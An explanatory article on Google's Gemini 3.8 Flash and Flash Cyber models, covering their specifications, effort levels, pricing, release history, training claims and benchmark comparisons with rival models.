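# Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber

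## What did Google release on 2 September 2026?

On 2 September 2026 Google released two AI models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. They belong to Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot of the same name and AI features in Google Search and Google's office software. Gemini 3.8 Flash is a low-priced general model. Google intends it mainly for writing software and for long professional tasks such as financial or legal analysis. Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber is a version for computer security. It searches code for vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use to break in, and writes patches to fix them.

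Both run on the same core model, according to Google's launch post, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*. Google tuned each for its job and set different limits on what each will do. The general model has safeguards against helping with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Cyber model permits more security work, so Google restricts it to applicants it trusts, including governments, critical infrastructure operators and software maintainers.

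Gemini 3.8 Flash went on general sale the same day. Developers can use it through the Gemini API, which lets their own programs send requests to the model, and companies can use it through Gemini Enterprise. Consumers need a paid Google AI Pro or Ultra subscription to use it in the Gemini app, Google Search's AI Mode and Google Sheets. Nobody outside Google can download either model and run it on their own machines, because Google keeps the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, private (Fame Systems, *Gemini 3.8 Flash and Flash Cyber*, 2026).

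### Tokens, agents and effort levels

Language models process text as tokens, units that are often only part of a word, and write their replies one token at a time. A common rule of thumb is that a token is about three-quarters of an English word. Input is everything a user or program gives the model, including documents, pictures and the conversation so far, and output is what the model generates. For 3.8 Flash, Google charges five times as much for an output token as for an input token.

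Output includes more than the answer on the screen, because models of this kind reason before they answer and the reasoning also uses tokens. *What's new in Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's developer guide to a later model, says that these thinking tokens count as output, both on the bill and toward the limit on a reply's length. A short answer can therefore be expensive if the model reasoned for a long time.

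Developers control this with the effort level, which sets how much the model reasons before it answers and can be low, medium or high. Google's interface calls it the thinking level. The Argon guide recommends low for simple or cost-sensitive work, medium for most tasks and high for difficult mathematics, science and code. Google also suggests testing a job at all three levels and keeping the lowest one that gives good enough results. The default for 3.8 Flash is medium, according to the Hindi edition of Google's developer guide, *Gemini 3.8 Flash में नया क्या है* ("What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash").

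Much of the launch post concerns agents. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and reacting to their results. A coding agent fixing a bug might search the program for the faulty part, change it, run the tests, read the error messages and try again. The software around the model, known as a harness, supplies the tools, runs each step and collects the result. The model usually receives the earlier steps again as input for each new one, so a long task can use many tokens even when the final change is a few lines.

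Google sells its main Gemini models in two tiers. Flash models are faster and cheaper, while Pro models are larger and Google intends them for the hardest tasks. In September 2026, however, Google's entry among the frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time, was not a Pro model.

### Specifications

The context window is the amount of material a model can take into account at once. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, the reference page for business customers, lists it as 1,048,576 tokens, or roughly 780,000 English words by the rule of thumb above. A single reply can be up to 65,536 tokens long, one sixteenth of the window. Google often rounds these figures to 1M and 64K.

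The model accepts text, images, audio and video, but outputs only text. This includes code, so it can build a game or an interactive map, but it cannot generate the images for them. In one of Google's demonstration games, a separate image model, Nano Banana, supplied the textures.

Google Cloud also sets a ceiling for each kind of input:

| Input | Limit per request |
|---|---|
| Images | 3,000 |
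| Documents | 3,000 files, each of up to 3,000 pages |
| Video | 10 files; about 45 minutes with sound, about an hour without |
| Audio | 1 file of about 8.4 hours |

The file and page limits can't both be reached in one prompt, because 3,000 files of 3,000 pages each would make nine million pages, far more than the context window can hold. The audio limit follows from the size of the window, because 8.4 hours of audio comes to roughly a million tokens, or about 33 tokens per second.

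A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which the information from its training stops. For 3.8 Flash, that date is March 2026, according to its model card, a short technical and safety summary that a developer publishes with a model. The card, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) by Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, adds that knowledge in some domains may reach only to January 2025, as in the rest of the Gemini 3 family. It does not name those domains, so users cannot easily tell whether an answer rests on information that is six or twenty months old. For anything recent, it is safer to supply the documents or let the model search.

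### From Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.8 Flash

The September release was the last in a quick run of Flash models. The table's final column shows the number of days since the previous main Flash model.

| Date in 2026 | Release | Days |
|---|---|---|
| February | Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | |
| 19 May | Gemini 3.5 Flash | |
| 21 July | Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash Cyber | 63 |
| 13 August | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 23 |
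| 2 September | Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber | 20 |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon, open to all customers | |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon, open to all customers | |

News reports gave two correct counts of these Flash releases, using different starting dates. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote on X of the "3rd Flash release in just 6 wks", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash takes on bigger AI models*. His count starts with 3.6 Flash on 21 July, 43 days before the September launch. Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, counted four models in a little under four months, starting with 3.5 Flash on 19 May.

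Neither count includes the side models. On 21 July Google also released 3.5 Flash-Lite and the first Flash Cyber, according to Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026). Adding those two and the September Cyber model would bring the total since May to seven. 3.8 Flash Cyber directly replaced 3.5 Flash Cyber, skipping the version numbers in between.

Google released 3.8 Flash only 20 days after 3.7 Flash, and the model card describes the newer model as based on the older one. Google continued to support 3.7 Flash for customers who care most about using few tokens.

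### The Pro model that did not arrive

Google released no new Pro model in those months. In its May launch post, *Gemini 3.5*, Google wrote that its staff were already using Gemini 3.5 Pro and that it expected to release the model "next month", but it did not do so in June. On 20 July eWeek, in *Google Promised Gemini 3.5 Pro by June, but It's Still Not Here* (2026), relayed a Bloomberg report that Google was trying to fix the model's weak coding. Later that month Google was testing 3.5 Pro with partners and would launch it "as soon as it's ready", according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026). By then Google had also begun to talk about the next generation.

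When 3.7 Flash appeared in mid-August, Axios noted in *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (2026) that 3.5 Pro was still missing. Google's website listed 3.5 Pro as "coming soon" on 3 September, the day after the 3.8 launch. Shao cited a Wall Street Journal report that Google had rejected internal candidates for 3.5 Pro because they did not improve enough on Flash.

That explanation fits with Bloomberg's, and it points to a problem Google had partly created. A larger model costs more to run, so customers need a clear reason to choose it. In May, Google had already reported that 3.5 Flash beat 3.1 Pro on demanding coding and agent tests. Each later Flash release raised the level of performance that a new Pro model had to exceed.

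Flash was also the easier tier to improve. People who spoke to the Journal said that changing a Flash model takes less computing capacity, so several research teams can try different approaches at once. Rising demand was another reason to improve it. Google's API was processing about 22 billion tokens a minute in the second quarter of 2026, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier, while the company was short of computing capacity. In those conditions a better cheap model is very valuable commercially, regardless of how it affects a company's standing at the frontier.

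Google's standing fell, and after the September launch its highest-scoring model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked tenth on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from several tests run by the independent firm Artificial Analysis.

Gemini 3.5 Pro seems never to have come out. On 1 October, The News International reported in *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026) that Google had cancelled it and shifted its attention to 3.8 Flash. The newspaper gave no statement from Google to support this, but the next large model Google announced belonged to a new generation, which is consistent with a cancellation. Customers who wanted a Pro model in the meantime had only 3.1 Pro. That was still a preview version at the start of October, according to *Gemini 4 Argon is for cyber defenders only*, a post on the developer site EveryDev.ai.

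### Gemini 4, and 3.8 Flash in December

Google announced that new generation on 30 September, four weeks after 3.8 Flash. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented its first model, also called Gemini 4 Argon, as a frontier model for coding, office work and cyber defence. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reported that only a small group of testers could use it at first, with a focus on defence against cyberattacks. Google opened it to developers, companies, scientists and consumers on 13 October. The release followed months of delays and a change of leadership at Google DeepMind, according to a Reuters report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

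Argon replaced 3.8 Flash as Google's strongest model on general sale, a position 3.8 Flash had held for about six weeks. Both models have a context window of 1,048,576 tokens, but a single Argon response can use all the space the input leaves free, while 3.8 Flash is limited to 65,536 tokens per response.

Google released Gemini 4 Carbon the same way. It announced the model on 28 October, and Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, called it the company's strongest. Cybersecurity companies got access first, and everyone else got it from 10 November, according to Moon (2026), in *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world*. Google restricted access to both models for about the first two weeks, whereas 3.8 Flash Cyber was a separate product with restricted access.

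By 3 December Google had added two more Gemini 4 models, Hydrogen and Neon, according to Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* (2026). All four models are named after chemical elements, without the labels Flash or Pro.

Gemini 3.8 Flash is probably still available in December 2026, though the evidence is indirect. Google set the model's introductory price to last until the end of the year, which suggests it didn't plan to withdraw the model sooner, and it kept 3.7 Flash available when it released 3.8. But both facts date from September, before any Gemini 4 model existed for customers to move to.

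## What changed between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash?

Google built 3.8 Flash from 3.7 Flash and has published little about how. In the model card, Google DeepMind refers readers to the 3.7 Flash card for details of the architecture, training data, data processing, hardware and software. That card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), in turn refers them to 3.6 Flash on the same points. Google has not disclosed 3.8 Flash's size either, according to Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Gemini 3.8 Flash (Medium)*.

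The card describes 3.8 Flash as "based on" 3.7 Flash. This could mean that Google trained the finished weights of 3.7 Flash further, or that it trained new weights with the same design and data. Further training is much more likely. Google released the models 20 days apart, and they have the same knowledge cutoff, context window and reply limit. They also run at similar speeds, whereas a much larger model would usually be slower. Artificial Analysis measured 3.7 Flash at about 340 tokens per second in *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and at 281 in *Gemini 3.7 Flash vs Grok 4.6*, and it measured 3.8 Flash at about 300 in *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026).

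The card doesn't explain what Google did in those 20 days. Google mentioned "algorithmic improvements" to the model's reasoning for 3.7 Flash, but for 3.8 Flash it lists better performance in software engineering and professional agent work without naming a method. It also adds one known limitation, that the model may use more tokens, especially at higher effort levels.

### How 3.8 Flash "works harder"

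That entry matches the launch post, where Google says the new model scores better because it "works harder", a "core design choice". On complex tasks, it takes extra reasoning steps and calls tools repeatedly. The Vietnamese edition of Google's developer guide, *Tính năng mới trong Gemini 3.8 Flash* ("What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash"), adds that the reasoning steps are smaller and that the model verifies its work as it goes.

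For example, one of the guide's sample requests is to look for race conditions in a payment system and rewrite the locks safely. A race condition is a fault that appears only when two operations happen at nearly the same time. Suppose a customer pays, the bank is slow to reply and the shop's software sends the payment again. If both payment requests check the order before either has marked it as paid, the customer pays twice. A lock prevents this by making one request wait until the other has finished.

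Google does not show the model's run, so this example is hypothetical. A model working quickly might read the payment code, notice the missing lock, add it, run the existing tests once and report success.

A model with the habits Google describes would split the job up. It might search the whole program for every place that can retry a payment, then write a test that sends two retries at the same moment and run it to confirm the double charge. After adding the lock, it would run that test again, then all the others. If a refund test then hung because the refund code and the payment code each held a lock the other was waiting for, the model would read the error, change the order of the locks and run everything again. The final patch would work and might be only a few lines longer than the quick one, but it might have taken twice as many steps.

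Doubling the number of steps can more than double the tokens used, because each step's input includes the earlier steps. If the code and instructions total 20,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, six steps use 150,000 input tokens and twelve use 372,000. Google's 90% discount on cached input, which the model has already processed, reduces the added cost.

When Artificial Analysis ran its Intelligence Index at high effort, 3.8 Flash generated an average of 48,000 output tokens per task, 30% more than 3.7 Flash, and took more turns in the agent tests. Average time per task rose from 2.2 minutes to 2.5.

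The difference may be much smaller on a single-step task. The developer Simon Willison, who tests new models by asking them to draw a pelican, posted on the forum Hacker News what one attempt cost with each model at high effort. The cost rose 6%, from 8.44 cents with 3.7 Flash to 8.97 cents with 3.8 Flash, at identical token prices. One run per model is weak evidence, but the result fits Google's description that the extra work comes mainly on long and difficult jobs.

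### What the effort levels change

Developers can limit the extra work by choosing a lower effort level. For 3.8 Flash, Google suggests low effort for live chat, first drafts and quick data analysis, and medium for complex code and agents.

Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives similar advice for video. It recommends low effort for searching a transcript, medium for lecture summaries and general questions, and high for following split-second movements in sport or reasoning across more than an hour of footage.

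Artificial Analysis ran both models at all three levels. The scores below are from its Intelligence Index, and the costs are averages per task at Google's introductory prices.

| Effort level | 3.7 Flash score | 3.7 Flash cost | 3.8 Flash score | 3.8 Flash cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 56 | $0.40 | 59 | $0.58 |
| Medium | 53 | $0.26 | 57 | $0.41 |
| Low | 51 | $0.16 | 52 | $0.24 |

These scores can be compared only with others from the same period, because the index has since changed. Artificial Analysis now gives 3.8 Flash at medium effort a score of 30.

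Gemini 3.8 Flash scores higher than 3.7 Flash at every effort level, by three points at high, four at medium and one at low. It also costs about 50% more at the same effort level, so a developer who switches to it and leaves the setting at medium should expect a larger bill.

The gain is smallest at low effort, where customers pay 50% more for a single point. This helps explain why Google Cloud still suggests 3.7 Flash to anyone whose priority is computing efficiency. It describes 3.8 Flash as more accurate and reliable "at the cost of higher token consumption". The table supports Google's suggestion for cheap, high-volume work. At medium effort, 3.7 Flash scores 53 for $0.26 a task, while 3.8 Flash at low effort scores 52 for $0.24. Of the six options in the table, only 3.7 Flash at low effort costs less than $0.24.

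Lower effort also saves time. At low effort, 3.8 Flash finishes an average task in 0.8 minutes, less than a third of the time it takes at high effort. At that setting, it matches 3.6 Flash's score at high effort and costs 30% less.

### Google's claims about training

Google also credits the way it trained the model, and two statements in its launch post go further than anything in the model card. Both statements apply to 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber.

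According to Google, agents sped up progress on both models by working in long-running loops to "recursively evaluate and refine" the models. In such a loop, agents test a model, the results lead to a change in the model, and the cycle repeats. The significance of this depends on who makes the change. In a modest version, agents could run the tests, sort the failures and write practice tasks aimed at the model's weaknesses, while researchers decide what to train on. In a more ambitious version, agents could also rewrite the training code, start new training runs and keep whatever scores better.

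The ambitious version would come close to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better versions of themselves with little human help. Shunyu Yao, a researcher at Google DeepMind, encouraged that reading by calling the release "one giant leap for RSI" on X, as Shao reported. Shao also compared the claim with Google's earlier ones. In May, Google described a "self-improvement loop" in which two agents built and played a game. In August, Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash* described a loop of three agents that helped train a robotics model. The September statement was the first of the three to concern the Gemini models themselves.

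Google gave no figures to support it. The launch post leaves out how many loops there were, how long they ran, which model powered the agents, how often people stepped in, and how much of the improvement came from the loops. Google has pointed to its rapid Flash releases as a sign of progress on self-improvement, but ordinary investment could also explain that pace. According to press reports cited by Shao, Google moved researchers and computing capacity into coding from the start of 2026. By April the company had a coding "strike team", with its co-founder Sergey Brin and Google DeepMind's technology chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, directly involved.

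Google's safety tests also make the ambitious version less likely. In August, Google DeepMind found that 3.7 Flash could complete individual coding tasks but could not combine them into a full research project without human help. It then judged that 3.8 Flash was not materially more capable in the areas its safety framework covers, which include AI research. Agents running on either model would therefore have needed a lot of supervision. A stronger, unreleased model might have needed less, but Google has not said that it used one.

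Google's other statement is that "a number of innovations" drove the gains in coding and reasoning, including "rigorous training in the highly demanding domain of cybersecurity". Security training could plausibly help with other work. To find a vulnerability, a model has to follow data through a large program, guess where something goes wrong and test the guess. A computer can often grade the result automatically by checking whether an attack crashes the program or whether a patch stops the attack.

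Automatic marking suits reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. If a model succeeds only when its patch works, testing the patch before answering makes success more likely, so training can strengthen that habit. Google describes this habit in 3.8 Flash, and it would be just as useful for work on a payment system that no one is attacking.

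Google has not said whether it trained the model this way. The word "including" also doesn't show how much of the gain came from security training, which could be most of it or very little. More practice on ordinary programming tasks could have had the same effect.

The test results are consistent with either explanation. Artificial Analysis found that the three-point rise at high effort came mainly from agent tests, especially τ³-Banking, a tool-use test on which the score rose 12 points to 45%. Google Cloud reports a smaller rise on its version of that test, from 30.9% to 38.1%. Google's figures show a slight fall, from 45.7% to 45.4%, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. The score on HLE-Verified, a related test, rose by only 1.3 points, to 54.9%. The new model seems to have about the same knowledge as the old one but to be better at long tasks.

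### Better training or longer reasoning?

Extra tokens also help most on longer jobs, so the higher scores could come from better training, more work per task, or both. To separate them, a tester would give both models the same tasks, harness and token allowance, and repeat the test at several allowances, perhaps from 10,000 to 80,000 output tokens per task. If 3.8 Flash won at every allowance, training would have made each token more useful. If the models tied at every allowance and 3.8 Flash pulled ahead only when neither had a set allowance, longer work would explain the gain. At the larger allowances, the harness might have to prompt 3.7 Flash to keep checking its work, since it tends to finish sooner.

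The results by effort level are a rough version of this experiment. The two models have the same token prices, so cost per task roughly measures how many tokens each one used. At about 40 cents a task, 3.8 Flash (medium effort) scores 57 and 3.7 Flash (high effort) scores 56. At about 25 cents, 3.7 Flash is a point ahead. Artificial Analysis reports scores as whole numbers, so a one-point gap could be anywhere from almost zero to almost two points.

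At equal cost, the two models perform about the same. Most of the three-point gain at high effort comes with extra work that costs another 18 cents per task.

Training may still have mattered a great deal. High is the top setting for 3.7 Flash, so these results can't show how it would score at 58 cents per task. With more steps, it might improve, or it might lose track of the task, repeat itself and make mistakes. If training taught 3.8 Flash to use extra steps well, its longer work is itself a result of better training.

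The comparison also can't test Google's two explanations separately. Only Google could run an experiment that does. It would train four copies of 3.7 Flash with the same amount of computing, giving one security tasks, putting another through the agent loops, doing both with a third and neither with the fourth. It would then compare all four on work unrelated to security. The launch post doesn't include such an experiment.

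Google continued this trend with Gemini 4 Argon. In the developer guide, Google warns that the model can spend more of its reply limit on thinking than earlier models did, and advises developers to raise any limit below about 32,000 tokens.

### What developers must change

A program that already runs well on 3.7 Flash may need only a new model name, `gemini-3.8-flash`, to switch. The remaining rules apply across the Gemini 3 family, according to Google Cloud, and mainly affect programs that still use older settings.

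| In an older program | With 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|
| `thinking_budget`, a number that limits reasoning | Replace it with `thinking_level`, set to low, medium or high |
| `temperature`, `top_p` and `top_k`, which adjust randomness | Google's servers ignore them |
| `candidate_count`, `frequency_penalty` and `presence_penalty` | The API returns an error |
| An opening that the developer writes for the model's reply | Remove it |
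| Results sent back from tools | Match the identifier, name and number of the model's requests |

The randomness settings have no effect in 3.8 Flash and produce no warning, so this change is the easiest to overlook. Many developers set one of them, temperature, to zero to get more consistent answers. Google suggests instead controlling consistency through the effort level and a response schema, a fixed format that the answer must follow.

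A conversation sent to 3.8 Flash cannot end with the model's own turn, so developers cannot write the opening of its reply. They use such openings to steer a model, for example by starting the answer with an opening bracket so that it continues in a data format. Programs that rely on this technique need another way to set the format, and a schema will often work.

In agents, the model also sometimes produces a malformed request when it writes a comment just before calling a tool. Google's remedy is to give the model a separate `update` function for its working notes, so that they don't get mixed up with the call.

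According to Google's specifications page, setting the effort level to "minimal" in 3.8 Flash returns an error. A less obvious change affects customers who move from Gemini 3.1 Pro without ever setting a level. Their effort drops from high, the default for 3.1 Pro, to medium, the default for 3.8 Flash.

Some customers moved to 3.8 Flash without changing any code. In Antigravity, Google's platform for coding agents, it became the default model for both the ready-made agent and the toolkit developers use to build their own. To run the ready-made agent on a different model, users have to select one in its configuration.

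## What does Gemini 3.8 Flash cost to use?

Until 31 December 2026, Google charges developers introductory prices for Gemini 3.8 Flash of $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens. On 1 January 2027, these double to the standard prices of $1.50 and $7.50, according to LiteLLM's *Day 0 support*, a guide for users of a tool that connects programs to AI models and tracks what they spend.

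The widely quoted price of $0.75 per million tokens covers only input. If a user sends a 2,000-token question and the model generates 1,000 tokens, including its reasoning, the input costs 0.15 cents and the output costs 0.375 cents, so output accounts for about 70% of the total.

| Per million tokens | Until 31 December 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $0.75 | $1.50 |
| Cached input | $0.075 | $0.15 |
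| Output, including reasoning | $3.75 | $7.50 |
| Cache storage, per hour | $0.50 | $1.00 |

The storage prices come from Google's mid-August price list, which covers 3.7 Flash. Kharisma (2026), in *Gemini 3.8 Flash pricing*, found that 3.8 Flash costs the same "line for line".

The 90% discount on cached input matters most for agents. The twelve-step job described earlier uses 372,000 input tokens, which would cost about 28 cents at the full rate. Only 42,000 of those tokens are new, so if the rest came from the cache, the input would cost less than 6 cents, plus any storage charge.

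Google halves its token prices for Batch, meant for large jobs that don't need an immediate answer, and for Flex, meant for requests that can tolerate delay. Priority service costs 80% more than the standard rate. Google also charges separately when the model uses Google Search. The first 5,000 searches a month are free and the rest cost $14 per thousand, so ten paid searches would add 14 cents to the cost of a job.

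### Why the bill rose while token prices stayed the same

Artificial Analysis measured an average cost per task of $0.58 for 3.8 Flash and $0.40 for 3.7 Flash, both at high effort. That is a 45% increase, although the two models have the same token prices. 3.8 Flash produces 30% more output, but this explains only a small part of the increase. Its 48,000 output tokens per task cost $0.18 at $3.75 per million. Most of the remaining $0.40 appears to come from input that the agent reads repeatedly. The table shows the same subtraction for 3.7 Flash and for 3.8 Flash at low effort.

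| Model and effort | Output tokens per task | Cost of output | Remaining cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 Flash, high | about 37,000 | $0.14 | $0.26 | $0.40 |
| 3.8 Flash, high | 48,000 | $0.18 | $0.40 | $0.58 |
| 3.8 Flash, low | about 14,000 | $0.05 | $0.19 | $0.24 |

The first token count follows from the 30% increase. The last is an estimate from the model's speed and its time per task.

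About 4 of the 18 cents that 3.8 Flash adds at high effort pay for extra output, and the other 14 pay for everything else. A developer who watched only the length of the model's replies would miss most of the increase. Developers can probably control an agent's cost better by limiting the number of steps, keeping unneeded files out of the conversation and making sure that repeated text comes from the cache.

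The $0.40 would buy about 530,000 input tokens at the full rate, or about 5.3 million at the cached rate. The true figure is somewhere in between, probably around a million or more. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that most input tokens in agent tests of a rival model, Claude Fable 5.1, came from the cache. If the same is true of 3.8 Flash, it processed at least 20 input tokens for every token it generated. That would not be unusual, since the open-weight model GLM-5.3-Flash used 9.74 billion input tokens and 124 million output tokens on a later version of the index, a ratio of 79 to 1, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash*.

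This breakdown is an estimate. Some of the remaining $0.40 pays for material the model reads for the first time, such as a long document, and subtraction cannot separate that from repeated reading. The cost is also partly modelled. According to its published method, Artificial Analysis combines the token counts from each test with the cache rate it usually observes for the model, because the rate in a single run may not be typical. The average covers both short questions and long agent jobs, so a customer's own tasks could cost far less or far more than $0.58.

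Lowering the effort level reduces input costs by a smaller percentage than output costs. Going from high to low cuts output by about 70% but the rest of the cost by only about half, because the model still has to read the task and its files.

### How long a task takes

Artificial Analysis estimates that 3.8 Flash takes 2.5 minutes per task at high effort. It calculates this by dividing the number of output tokens by the model's output speed. A real job can take longer because an agent also has to wait for its tools, such as a test suite that takes ten minutes to run however fast the model is.

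The method also helps to explain why the figures for 3.7 Flash changed. Artificial Analysis reported an average of 1.7 minutes per task in August but 2.2 minutes in September, for the same model and effort level. Generating 37,000 tokens takes 2.2 minutes at 281 tokens per second, the lower of the firm's two speed measurements for the model. The model may have run more slowly after launch, perhaps because more customers were using it. The apparent slowdown from 3.7 to 3.8 Flash could therefore partly disappear, or grow, as the load on Google's servers changes.

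3.8 Flash at high effort was faster than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra at maximum effort (3.3 minutes) but slower than Claude Fable 5.1 at medium effort (2.1 minutes).

### The price in January 2027

Google will double all its token rates for 3.8 Flash on 1 January. On the launch version of the index, the average cost per task would rise from $0.58 to about $1.16 at high effort, from $0.41 to $0.82 at medium and from $0.24 to $0.48 at low. A customer who now uses high effort would have to switch to low to avoid a larger bill.

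Going back to 3.7 Flash would not avoid the increase either, because its rates double on the same day. It would then cost about $0.80 per task at high effort. It would still be cheaper than 3.8 Flash by the same proportion as before.

Users can keep paying today's token prices by using Batch or Flex, which will cost $0.75 for input and $3.75 for output, half the new standard rate. Both suit jobs such as summarising thousands of documents overnight. Batch is much less useful for an agent, which needs the result of one step before it can start the next, so Flex is more practical if the user can accept delays.

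The January price increase appears to be going ahead, though the evidence is a few months old. Google listed it in August for 3.6 and 3.7 Flash, LiteLLM gave the same date when 3.8 Flash came out, and Kharisma repeated it on 8 September. Google could still extend the discount, but until it does, the higher rate is the safer assumption for 2027 budgets.

Even then, 3.8 Flash output will cost less than the $9.00 per million tokens Google charges for 3.5 Flash output. Input will cost the same for both models, at $1.50 per million tokens.

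### Comparison with rival models

3.8 Flash looks far cheaper than the strongest American models when compared by token price. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.1. Willison reported that OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, its largest GPT-5.6 model, at $5 and $30. OpenAI later reduced those prices to $4 and $20. Willison (2026) reports in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* that OpenAI also cut the price of the mid-sized GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% on 30 July.

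The gap is smaller when Artificial Analysis measures the cost of whole tasks. It changed the tests in its index twice within days of the 3.8 Flash launch, so the table puts the two sets of results in separate columns, and costs are comparable only within a column.

| Model and effort | Cost per task, launch version | Cost per task, later in September |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | $0.58 | $1.24 |
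| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | $0.41 | $0.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, max | $0.53 | $1.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | – | $1.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | – | $0.81 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | $3.76 | $7.63 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | – | $0.25 |

The later figures for Gemini and Sol come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.8 Flash vs GPT-5.6 Sol*. The other figures in that column come from a slightly earlier release of the index with almost the same tests, which Artificial Analysis described in its announcement of version 4.3.

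Costs roughly doubled because the new tests require more work. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed a set of science questions that had become too easy and added AA-Briefcase, in which agents work on business projects with thousands of source files. Version 4.3 then added harder programming tasks. Such changes can raise costs even more for some models. At its second-highest effort level, Fable 5.1 cost $2.72 per task at the start of September, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists $10.85 on version 5.0 of the index, with the same token prices.

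For the same reason, the $0.58 that 3.8 Flash cost at launch is not directly comparable to the $0.58 that GLM-5.3-Flash now costs on version 5.0.2. When Artificial Analysis ran the two models on similar tests in September, GLM-5.3-Flash cost about a fifth as much as 3.8 Flash.

At maximum effort, Fable 5.1 costs over six times as much per task as 3.8 Flash in both columns, though the January increase in 3.8 Flash's price would cut that to about three times. Fable 5.1's successor, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, costs $8 for input and $40 for output, a fifth less per token than Fable 5.1.

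Terra is much closer to 3.8 Flash. At launch, Terra cost five cents less than Flash at high effort and scored slightly lower. Flash at medium effort matched Terra's score and cost 12 cents less, but at January's rates Flash would cost $0.82, compared with $0.53 for Terra.

At high effort, Sol costs $0.81 per task, about a third less than 3.8 Flash at high effort, and scores one point higher. It costs less even though its token prices are more than five times Google's, because it uses far fewer tokens. Sol generates about 13,000 output tokens per task, compared with 71,000 for 3.8 Flash, so output costs about 26 or 27 cents per task with either model.

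Sol's advantage must then come from input. Excluding output, Sol's bill is about 55 cents and Flash's is 97 cents, even though Google charges much less per token. If both models draw a similar share of their input from the cache, 3.8 Flash reads roughly nine times as much input as Sol. Sol also finishes sooner, taking 3.2 minutes to Flash's 3.8 minutes, although it generates tokens at less than a quarter of Flash's speed.

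From January, 3.8 Flash at high effort would cost $2.48 on these tests if usage stayed the same, which is more than Sol costs at maximum effort. OpenAI still charged $4 and $20 for Sol at the end of November, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol*, although OpenAI had by then released a newer model, GPT-6 Sol.

On launch day, Artificial Analysis placed 3.8 Flash on the Pareto frontier for score and cost, meaning no other model beat it on both. When the firm updated the index two days later, the frontier included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese company Z.AI, but none from Google. The cause may have been the new tests, the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, or both.

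GLM-5.3-Flash, made by Z.AI, is the cheapest model in the table, listed at $0.15 for input and $0.50 for output, and it scored a point above 3.8 Flash on the September tests. Its weights are public, so customers can choose among many hosting companies or run it themselves. However, it generates only about 52 tokens per second, compared with about 300 for 3.8 Flash, and its average task on the newest version of the index takes 42.7 minutes. That may not matter for a job that runs overnight, but 3.8 Flash could be worth the extra dollar to a programmer waiting for the result.

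## How does it compare with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol?

In early September 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 59 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 66 for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's score was the highest Artificial Analysis had measured for any model. Claude Opus 5, the strongest Anthropic model in Google's launch table, scored 63. Each score is for the model's highest effort level.

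The gap between 3.8 Flash and Sol is small. Sol also scored 59 at xhigh, the setting just below its maximum. In July it scored 59 at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade some of the answers and found that this changed most scores by less than a point. The new graders may therefore explain part of Sol's rise since July.

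Fable 5.1's seven-point lead over 3.8 Flash is harder to dismiss, because it is as large as the difference between 3.8 Flash's scores at high and low effort.

Fable 5.1's score includes some output from other models. When Anthropic's safety system flags a request, it can pass the request to Claude Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, and these models produced about 4% of the output tokens in the test. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that testers can either let the substitute answer, which measures what a customer would get, or count the flagged task as a failure. Artificial Analysis let the substitutes answer. Both substitutes score lower than Fable 5.1 on the index, so they are unlikely to be the reason for its lead.

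### How the index works

The index is a weighted average of test results. Artificial Analysis (2026) published the weights in June, and the August update kept the same tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Produce professional work, such as reports and spreadsheets | 20% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete technical jobs by typing commands | 16% |
| τ³-Banking | Handle customer service for a financial company | 14% |
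| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer 2,500 expert academic questions | 12% |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Recall facts | 8% |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Avoid guessing when it does not know | 4% |
| SciCode | Write scientific programs | 8% |
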